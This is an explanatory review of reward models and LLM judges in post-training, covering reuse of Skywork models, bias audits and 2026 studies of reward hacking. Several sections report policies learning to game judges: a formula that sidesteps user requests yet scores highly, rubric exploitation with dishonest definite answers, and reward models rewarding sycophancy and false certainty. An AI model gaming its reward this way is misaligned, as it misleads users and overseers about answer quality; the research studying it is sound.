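|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 | 373 |
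| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 | 73 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable. The gap between chosen and rejected answers is widest for HelpSteer3, but the reward model didn't work best on its prompts in training. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model could separate HelpSteer3's existing answers but had trouble scoring the policy's new ones consistently.

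The team also reports that training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following, so it filtered them. It found prompts for instruction following and agent tasks unsuitable too, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer met a complex set of constraints. A scalar Skywork model had done poorly on IF-RewardBench, apparently for the same reason.

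Amazon trained on filtered prompts from HH-RLHF, one of the oldest public collections, but not on its answers or labels. The policy wrote new answers, and the Skywork model scored them.

The team trained with GRPO and a linear length penalty, which lowers an overlong answer's score only if that score is positive. Because a Bradley-Terry score has no meaningful zero, the cutoff at zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would not affect GRPO without the penalty, but it would subject more overlong answers to the penalty.

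The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard v2, where Claude Sonnet 4 compares each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4.

| Model | Hard prompts (%) | Creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air before RLHF | 83.1 | 38.6 |
| Rufus-Air after RLHF | 89.1 | 53.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, the developer's chat version | 55.0 | 60.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 74.5 | 61.5 |

The other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. Creative writing improved most but remained behind both rivals, and the team has not tried a reward model tuned for style. The team tracked the reward on Arena-Hard v2 prompts every five steps, so the test was not fully separate from the training. The results show that a downloaded 8B scorer can improve a 106B policy, but they don't show that this scorer was the best one for it, because the comparison included only one reward model.

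### Labels, baselines and stand-ins for people

A reward model can also label training data outside reinforcement learning. For the Swiss language model *Apertus* (2025), the developers scored existing answers to uncontroversial prompts with the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. They then trained their 8B and 70B models on the scored answers using QRPO, a method that can learn from a fixed set of answers. For controversial topics, where a general measure of quality is less appropriate, they used a Qwen3-32B judge with a written charter.

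A year later, the Apertus team changed its approach. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), it scored the preference data by prompting a general chat model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, to judge four aspects of each answer. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for a Japanese model. Its developers sampled four answers to each prompt, had OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b score them, and used the best and worst as a training pair.

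The Apertus team also compared two sources of feedback in a short final stage for its 8B model, in which written feedback steers the model towards the charter. The model's answers won 73.2% of comparisons on how well they followed the charter when it judged itself, and 67.4% when Qwen3.6-27B was the judge. But self-judging lowered its mathematics scores by about 3%, so the team used the Qwen judge.

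At least two other organisations have used Skywork's models to train their language models, but one has since switched to a general model. These cases don't show how common the practice is. Download counts would also be weak evidence, because they don't distinguish training runs from quick tests.

Researchers also use the released models as baselines. *AdaJudge* (2026) compares a new reward model design with two of Skywork's 2024 models. It also compares the design with URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, whose developers started from Skywork's 8B Llama checkpoint and replaced its output layer with one that scores several attributes and estimates its own uncertainty.

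Experiments on reward hacking need a measure of true quality that can be applied many thousands of times, so researchers usually use a strong reward model in place of human judges. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used Skywork's 8B Llama model from 2024 for this purpose. They trained a small reward model on the Skywork model's labels for pairs of answers and trained a policy against the small model. They then had the Skywork model compare the policy's answers with reference answers.

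Ordinary training failed in the expected way. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate on general instructions fell from 37.8% before reinforcement learning to 26.9% after it. In a summarisation run, the small model's reward kept rising while the Skywork score fell sharply.

Ono and colleagues argue that the worst errors are those that flip the sign of an advantage, because training then makes a bad answer more likely. They measure how easily this could happen. Let $h_j$ be the small reward model's internal state for answer $j$, from which its last layer computes the score, and let $\bar h$ be the group's average state. The smallest change to that layer's weights that could flip the sign of the advantage $A_j$ is

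$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets the level of caution. Suppose two answers have an advantage of 0.5, but the first is 1 unit from the group's average state and the second is 5 units away. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5, so training makes the second answer less likely instead of more likely.

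This raised the win rate on general instructions to 48.6%. The method needs the reward model's last layer but not its training data, which outside developers often don't have. A rival method did better in one summarisation test, 78.3% to 66.0%. All of these win rates are based on judgments from one Skywork model, which the researchers also used to choose each method's settings, so they don't show whether people would prefer the same policies.

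### Words and values that the models favour

Researchers who have a reward model's weights can test it on questions that no benchmark contains. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2.

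For a small Gemma model, variants of "love" and "wonder" scored near the top, while "blacks" scored near the bottom, among words such as "killers" and "massacres". The researchers also used a gradient-based search to find longer answers, and in these too, references to some groups lowered the score. They suggest that harmlessness training may be responsible, because if a group's name often appears in hateful training text, the model may learn to penalise the name itself. Rankings could also differ widely between models from the same developer, so swapping one high-scoring reward model for another may change which values a policy learns.

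Much of the disagreement depended on the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), used word lists from psychology to compare how reward models rank words about agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

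The researchers found the same difference in the chat models and pretrained models underneath. If Gemma gives a word the probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, they compute

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p).$$

A positive result means Llama favours the word. If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and Llama gives it 0.2, the result is −0.44. The first factor keeps rare words from dominating. If Gemma gives a word a probability of one in a million and Llama gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is much larger in size, at −6.9, but the result is close to zero. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models.

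To see whether preference data removes the difference, the team trained reward models on small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs from another collection, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and both other families. These tests mostly concern one-word answers, and the team did not train policies with the reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's longer answers is unknown.

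### Finding biases and repairing them

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including three of Skywork's V2 models, for older and better-known faults. In one test, each model compared a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem with a correct one that was either about 170 words long or padded to about 480. A reward model from 2023 favoured the padded solutions. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded, apparently because efforts to remove a preference for long answers had gone too far.

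All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and when both answers were wrong, the models scored the one without the hedge higher. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for sounding certain even when it is wrong.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a model could answer correctly on its own, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt.

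| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agrees with a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

The model Amazon used did best, but it still agreed with the user's mistake in almost a quarter of the cases that it otherwise got right.

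Fein and colleagues repaired some of the faults without retraining. To remove the penalty on doubt, they averaged the model's internal states for hedged answers and for direct ones and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every internal state $h$ before the last layer computed the score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This reduced the penalty in all five models and left their average RewardBench 2 accuracy at 70.1%. Applying the same method to length lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The method failed for sycophancy because whenever it made the models agree less often with mistaken users, they also agreed less often with correct ones.

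Other repairs also change the parameters. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that changes only the last layer and selects the correction for each new dataset. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), the researchers generated explanations of a reward model's scores and looked for suspect patterns in them. They had GPT-4o rewrite rejected answers to include one of these patterns without improving the content. They then fine-tuned released models, including a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, to keep rejecting the rewritten answers. The Skywork model improved, though it had started out stronger than the others.

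A third group of studies uses the network's internals for other purposes. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for examining reward models. In its demonstration, a Skywork model penalised confident wording and heavy formatting, while ArmoRM rewarded both, but each result comes from two pairs of answers. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies language models that refine a whole text over many passes. It uses gradients from Skywork models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to push the unfinished text towards a higher score. An API that returns only scores would not provide these gradients.

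The repair by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, depends on published data instead. They trained a 9B Gemma reward model on Skywork's 2024 preference pairs and asked which pairs had taught it to favour long, heavily formatted answers. To find out, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model. If the versions that fit a certain pair better also do better on the hard part of RM-Bench, where polish misleads, then giving that pair more weight in training should help. For a benchmark loss $\phi$, a pair's loss $\ell_j$ and the average training loss $L$, the measure is

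$$\chi_j = -\text{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_j - L),$$

with the covariance taken over the altered versions. A negative $\chi_j$ means that more weight on pair $j$ should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers computed a weight for every pair and trained the model again. One version of the weights aimed at three losses, one for each level of difficulty, and another at fifteen, which also separated the subjects.

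| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

Scores rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs but fell by 14.0 on easy ones, where a preference for polish leads to the right choice. Some loss on easy pairs is intended, since the target explicitly includes it. Scores also fell by 1.4 and 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, which is the more independent test because the targets came from RM-Bench.

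The weights also helped to explain a side effect of the first version, which did much worse on safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it by changing how they used those pairs in training. Weights computed on the 9B model also worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly for Llama, which suggests that much of the bias lies in the data.

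### The case for releasing reward models

The most practical argument for release is cost. Because the developers released their weights, Amazon got a trained scorer without paying for annotation, and the Oxford group behind the token searches could study ten models that it had not trained.

How much a release saves other researchers depends on the model's size. The reward models in these training runs had 8 billion parameters, and nearly all of those in the audits had 27 billion or fewer. None of these studies used NVIDIA's 550B judge, which had been out for only a few months and which few university groups could run. General chat models also reduce the value of a dedicated release, because teams that can download gpt-oss-120b or a large Qwen model already have a judge that accepts written criteria.

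A released reward model may also be a poor match for a new policy, so Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe rather than reusing the checkpoint for reinforcement learning. Rufus-Air is a partial counterexample, because its policy improved even though it came from the GLM family and the reward model came from Qwen. Amazon didn't train a GLM-based reward model for comparison, so a matched one might have worked even better.

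A policy matched with a related reward model could earn reward for a familiar style. Fein and colleagues found that reward models respond slightly to how closely a text resembles a particular language model's style, with correlations that averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Style can't fully explain the RewardBench 2 results, however, because the matched policies there also did better on outside benchmarks.

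Reproducibility is a stronger argument, because a downloaded checkpoint doesn't change. Other researchers can repeat Ono and colleagues' experiment with the same reward model standing in for human preference. But repeating a result doesn't show that the model's scores are right, and some research needs the training data as well as the weights. *Patterning in Practice* was possible because Skywork had published its 2024 preference pairs. Skywork has not published the pairs for its V2 models.

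Licences limit who can repeat the work, and training data can too. Skywork's strongest V2 models are released under Meta's Llama licence, which a company may not want to accept for a product. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B was trained on Skywork's 2024 preference pairs with labels added by GPT-4o, and those labels are a legal risk for companies.

The best-supported argument for releasing reward models' weights is that outsiders can audit them. Outside researchers found that leading reward models gave lower scores to the names of some groups and to honest expressions of uncertainty, and higher scores to answers that agreed with mistaken users. Benchmark scores had not revealed any of these problems, and outsiders also published fixes for one of them. But a model can stay in use after an audit. Skywork's 8B model from 2024 was among the ten in the 2025 token search, and researchers were still using it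 as a stand-in for human preference in April 2026. That may be harmless for comparing training methods on summaries, but it would matter more in a study of fairness.

The most serious objection is that a popular reward model could pass the same errors to many policies. The public models are also less varied than one might expect from their number. All ten in the token search were built on Llama or Gemma, and at least four came from Skywork or one of its checkpoints. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), an audit of five models, warns that INF-ORM and a Skywork model may show the same patterns because they share training data. Both learned from Skywork's pairs, so comparing one with the other is not a fully independent check. Ono and colleagues point out that averaging several reward models doesn't help where they all make the same mistake.

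This objection applies to private reward models too if they start from the same few base models, and outsiders would have no way to notice. The audits examined reward models, not the chatbots trained with them, so nobody has yet traced one reward model's error into several released chatbots. Researchers could start with Rufus-Air and the first Apertus, which both learned from Skywork-Reward-V2 models and have documented training. Fein and colleagues found that both of the reward models used penalize expressions of doubt, so researchers could test whether each chatbot expresses less doubt after that training stage than before it.

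## 2026: Policies that exploit written judges

NVIDIA's reasoning judges reduced reward hacking by its stronger policies but didn't end it, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives no measurements. Other researchers measured such hacking in 2026 by training policies against written judges and having stronger judges grade the results.

### Judges with and without reasoning

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated scores from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the true standard of quality. The model scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores, using about 164,000 examples. Some judges output a score directly, much as a scalar reward model does. Others learned to reason first, imitating gpt-oss-120b, and then give a score.

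After this training, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but they produced very different policies. Policies trained with the direct judges earned more and more reward, but after a while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This happened even with a 14B judge. Giving the direct judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not produce strong policies either. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

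The researchers then read the Llama policy's answers and found that the high scores were undeserved. The policy had learned a formula that avoided the user's request but earned high ratings from judges. The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not involved in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, the 8B policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

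The reasoning judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may share its blind spots. A policy that exploits those blind spots would score well with both the judges and the standard. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit in the usual way, but not that it leads to better answers. Arena Hard is also a common test for policies trained with released reward models, so a large gain on it should be checked by people.

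### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study from Scale AI, separates the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each prompt with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o mini as the judge and another used gpt-oss-120b, with all other settings the same.

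A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policies' answers on the same rubrics. To measure exploitation, the researchers compared each policy with its version from 25 training steps earlier. They calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge was rejected by all three panel judges. If the new credits were worth 20 points and all three panel judges rejected criteria worth 8 of those points, the exploitation rate would be 40%.

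| Field | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o mini, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, but with gpt-oss-120b the two stayed close together. Larger policies didn't help, since exploitation rose in the same way in medical runs with 14B and 32B policies.

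Part of that rise could occur without any exploitation, because a judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits as real improvement slows. HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians, provides a separate check. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 29.3% on HealthBench after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b finished at 31.6%.

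The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the specific one. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also hardly changed during training, so the policies seem to have caused more of the same kinds of mistake rather than new kinds.

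The panel is also fallible. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81. The stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b, matched them at about 80, and the weaker one, GPT-4o mini, scored 75 to 76. A gap of only about five points between the training judges was enough to produce very different training runs.

### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

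A policy can earn reward for worse answers even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. The Scale AI researchers had the panel of three models compare the original model with the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
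|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% depends on whether the answer avoids faults or makes true claims. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might be wrong or padded. During training, the policy's answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more incorrect claims. The researchers have not yet shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Doing so would require training on rubrics with different weights.

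The comparison without rubrics wasn't entirely neutral. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it counts against a policy that has learned to write long lists. Nobody asked physicians which answers they would prefer. The same policy's gain on HealthBench doesn't settle whether its answers are better, because about three quarters of the weight in those rubrics also rewards answers for what they include.

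### ImpossibleRubrics

A rubric that rewards definite content is a problem when the honest answer is that the evidence is missing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) includes 169 tasks of this kind. Each pairs a question that presses for a firm conclusion with a closed set of documents that can't support one. The documents may conflict, for example, or the question may rest on a false premise. Another 48 tasks look similar but have an answer, so researchers can also detect rubrics that reward refusal too readily.

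One task asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, as if the lack of trials meant a probability of zero. An answer tailored to this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no such probability scored 36.

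The test begins with a language model writing a rubric from the question and documents, without any hint that the question is unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer $a^*$ meant to score as highly as possible, whether or not it is honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one, $a_0$. Last comes the oracle, which decides whether $a^*$ is dishonest. The oracle is also Claude Opus 5, but it works from a certificate prepared for the task, which lists the claims that the evidence permits and those it rules out. With $J$ for the judge's score, a rubric counts as exploited if

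$$J(a^*) \ge J(a_0) \quad \text{and} \quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate.}$$

A tie counts as a failure, since equal scores would give a policy no reason to learn the honest answer.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 tasks. They also report results for 45 hard tasks, chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed on them.

| Rubric writer | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
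|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Reference rubric based on the certificate | | 0% |

The selection inflates the rates on the hard tasks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote three new rubrics for each task, its average rate fell from 98% to 82%. The certificate-based rubrics also had an advantage, because the same certificates decided which answers were dishonest. Still, their results show that a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks if its author knows what the evidence supports.

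Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was larger than chance would easily explain.

The choice of oracle mattered more than this instruction did. The researchers took 45 answers written to exploit Claude Opus 5's rubrics and changed only the oracle. The exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the oracle, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The exploitation rates in the main results may therefore be too low, although GPT-5.6-sol also rejected three of the 45 honest answers. Comparisons between rubric writers are more reliable than the absolute rates.

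Qin and colleagues' attacker reads the rubric. They didn't train a policy, which would see only its scores and have to find the same weakness by trial and error. A policy could still learn to sound certain in general if many rubrics favour definite answers. Fein and colleagues found that scalar reward models also score expressions of doubt too low, so writing the criteria down doesn't by itself remove that bias.

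### Training that tolerates wrong rewards

Other experiments showed that training can succeed despite many wrong rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (April 2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each problem has three tests, so a program can compute the correct reward. The researchers reversed some test results at random, making a new selection each time a problem came up.

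| Results reversed, each with 10% probability | Final score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.4 |
| Every result for every answer to the prompt | 88.3 |
| One test's results for every answer | 88.1 |
| Every result for one answer | 86.3 |
| Individual results | 85.2 |

The model had scored 48.7% before training, so even the most harmful errors in the table removed little of the gain. When the researchers reversed every result for a prompt, the score fell by no more than about one point at error rates up to 20%, and by two points at 30%. It dropped sharply once the error rate reached 40%. These measurements are rough, and the true effect at a 20% error rate could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

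A September study with some of the same researchers, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), moved from code to rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical tasks from HealthBench and on legal and financial tasks from PRBench, whose rubrics were written by professionals. The errors came from the 12 language models used as training judges, rather than being injected. These judges sometimes gave credit for criteria an answer had missed and sometimes denied it for criteria the answer had met. The researchers measured these mistakes against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also graded the trained policies. On the hard HealthBench tasks, the judges disagreed with these references on 15% to 48% of criteria.

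| Training judge | Disagreement with the references | 8B policy's score | 1.7B policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 16 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 34 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19% | 28 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21% | 34 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 23% | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 35% | 29 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 48% | 21 | 3 |

Judges with very different error rates produced similar policies. Qwen3 Next 80B made nearly twice as many errors as gpt-oss-20b, but the 8B policy did equally well when trained with either. The exception was Qwen3 8B, which had a moderate error rate but whose policies collapsed. The 8B policy started as a copy of this judge, but policies of other sizes also collapsed, so self-judging alone doesn't explain the collapse. The researchers have not found the cause.

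Accurate judges are also expensive. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 in its more careful setting. Policies trained with the Gemma judge came within one point of the best ones, averaged over all three fields. However, the researchers singled out the Gemma judge after seeing the results, and they never trained a policy with Claude Opus 4.6, so they don't know whether the more expensive judge would have produced a better policy.

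### Random errors and repeated ones

Error rates alone can't explain why some judges train a policy well and others don't. Before the medical training began, GPT-4o mini disagreed with the panel on 17% of criteria, and the policy it trained learned to exploit it. Random reversals at a similar rate lowered the coding model's score by about a point, and Gemma 4 26B, which disagreed with the panel on 21% of criteria, was one of the best training judges.

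A small example shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose a policy writes eight answers, four of which meet a criterion. With correct rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO gives the good answers an advantage of 1 and the others −1. If the judge reverses all eight verdicts with probability $p$, the average advantage becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At a 20% error rate, a good answer still gets an average advantage of 0.6, so the signal is weaker but has the right sign. At 40% the advantage falls to 0.2, which fits the sharp drop in the coding experiment, and at 50% it is zero.

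Now suppose that the judge's only error is to accept every bad answer that vaguely mentions the right topic. If two of the four bad answers do this, six answers receive a reward of 1 and two receive 0. The vague answers then get an advantage of 0.58, the same as the good ones. This error doesn't average out over more prompts, since it always rewards the same kind of answer. If vague answers are easier to write, the policy will write more of them, and the judge will make the mistake more often. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye note that their controlled errors don't include such persistent blind spots. They also let language models predict the test results, which allows for these blind spots. The best score was 87.1% with a 30B judge and 70.4% with a 4B judge, against 90.0% with real tests.

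The rubric experiments are harder to reconcile because cheap judges such as Gemma presumably make systematic mistakes too. One difference is training length. The HealthBench runs by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues ended after about 100 steps and their PRBench runs after about 50, while Scale AI's medical policy, trained with a weak judge, kept improving on HealthBench until step 200. Longer runs might have shown a decline.

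The studies also measure success differently. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues graded policies only with rubrics, so they would not have noticed the loss of quality that Scale AI's panel found when judging without rubrics. The PRBench runs show signs of a similar drift. The average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the limit of 5,000, and by the end 35% to 96% of answers reached it. The researchers did not test whether the extra text was useful.

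On HealthBench, the two studies roughly agree. Scale AI's medical policy still improved when trained with the weak judge, gaining a little over half as much as it did with the strong judge. A fallible judge can therefore be good enough for a short run scored on the same rubrics. The evidence doesn't support using one for a long run without an independent check.

### What the remedies achieve

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy. Replacing GPT-4o mini with gpt-oss-120b cut exploitation by more than half. It also reduced the decline in overall quality, rated without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Quality still fell in both fields because a better judge can't apply a criterion that the rubric lacks. NVIDIA used a stronger judge for Ultra but hasn't reported how much exploitation remained.

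Another approach is to change the criteria before the policy has time to exploit them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained story-writing policies on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. The policies kept improving on their criterion for 200 steps, but the stories' overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest receives half the weight, and the older ones share the other half. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers on each criterion, and an answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With three criteria in use, an answer that wins 6 of 7 comparisons on the newest and 3 and 4 of 7 on the others earns

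$$0.5 \times \tfrac{6}{7} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{3}{7} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.68.$$

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and tested which part of the method mattered. The table shows the trained model's win rate against the untrained model on FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 judges responses to story prompts, and its improvement on HealthBench.

| Training method | FictionBench win rate (%) | HealthBench improvement (%) |
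|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria, answers scored separately | 57.5 | 8.3 |
| Fixed criteria, answers compared | 69.6 | |
| Added criteria, answers scored separately | 55.7 | 13.4 |
| Added criteria, answers compared | 73.9 | 14.6 |

Comparing answers produced most of the gain in fiction, where an absolute score is hard to assign. In medicine, adding criteria gradually produced nearly all the gain. The full method kept improving the stories for more than 1,000 steps, while improvement with a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred.

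Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than another language model's verdict, but the other story in each pair came from the untrained model, so the comparison didn't test whether the changing criteria helped. The HealthBench result has the usual weakness of a rubric score, and the researchers drew their 13 medical criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics. The method also needs many judgments. With eight answers and 13 criteria, the judge makes 364 comparisons per prompt.

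*Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the target with less work by leaving out criteria at random during training. This narrowed the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's for policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, without measurably reducing performance on the training tasks. When Motwani and colleagues tried random omission with a fixed rubric, the FictionBench win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7%, but the win rate on another writing test fell from 61.1% to 55.4%.

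The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy reduced the FictionBench win rate of Rubric Curriculum RL from 73.9% to 50.5%, which is no better than the untrained model. Liu, Yu and colleagues left the penalty out because it had not improved their policies.

Developers can also stop training before the decline, if they can detect it without a costly panel. The Scale AI researchers place the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample answers. They then measure how probable the policy finds each of these answers $y$ with the rubric $C$ and without it:

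$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}.$$

The result is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's reward gave no signal to stop. The benefit was small, however. In the medical runs with GPT-4o mini, the version with the highest training reward scored only 0.5% to 1.8% below the best panel score, and choosing by the new measure reduced that gap to at most 0.13%. The measure also can't detect a faulty rubric. With the strong judge, the measure kept rising to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

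Better rubrics would address that problem. The Scale AI researchers suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults, though they haven't tested this. NVIDIA has tried something similar for unsupported answers. It trained one of Ultra's specialist models partly on tasks that reward it for declining to answer when uncertain, and adjusted the reward during training so that the model would not decline too often. The score on a test of avoiding invented answers rose from 46.3 to 87.0 after the specialist training. NVIDIA trained the specialist on other tasks at the same time, so the reward for declining may account for only part of the gain.

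## 2026: How far one reward model reaches across agents and specialist fields

DeepSeek required a generalist reward model to accept one, two or many answers and to judge accurately in many fields. With judges that take written principles, "generalist" has also come to mean able to apply any criterion a developer states. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may accept any number of answers but judge legal ones poorly, or judge legal answers well but fail to apply an instruction to value brevity.

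The claim about formats has the best support, at least for text. A developer can make a general language model score one answer or choose among several by changing its prompt. Trained judges are less flexible. Rubric-RM, for example, only compares pairs, so to test it on RewardBench 2's Ties category, Chen and colleagues had to run every pair of answers in both orders and convert the wins into scores. Text-only judges also can't read screenshots, which are part of the record when an agent operates a computer.

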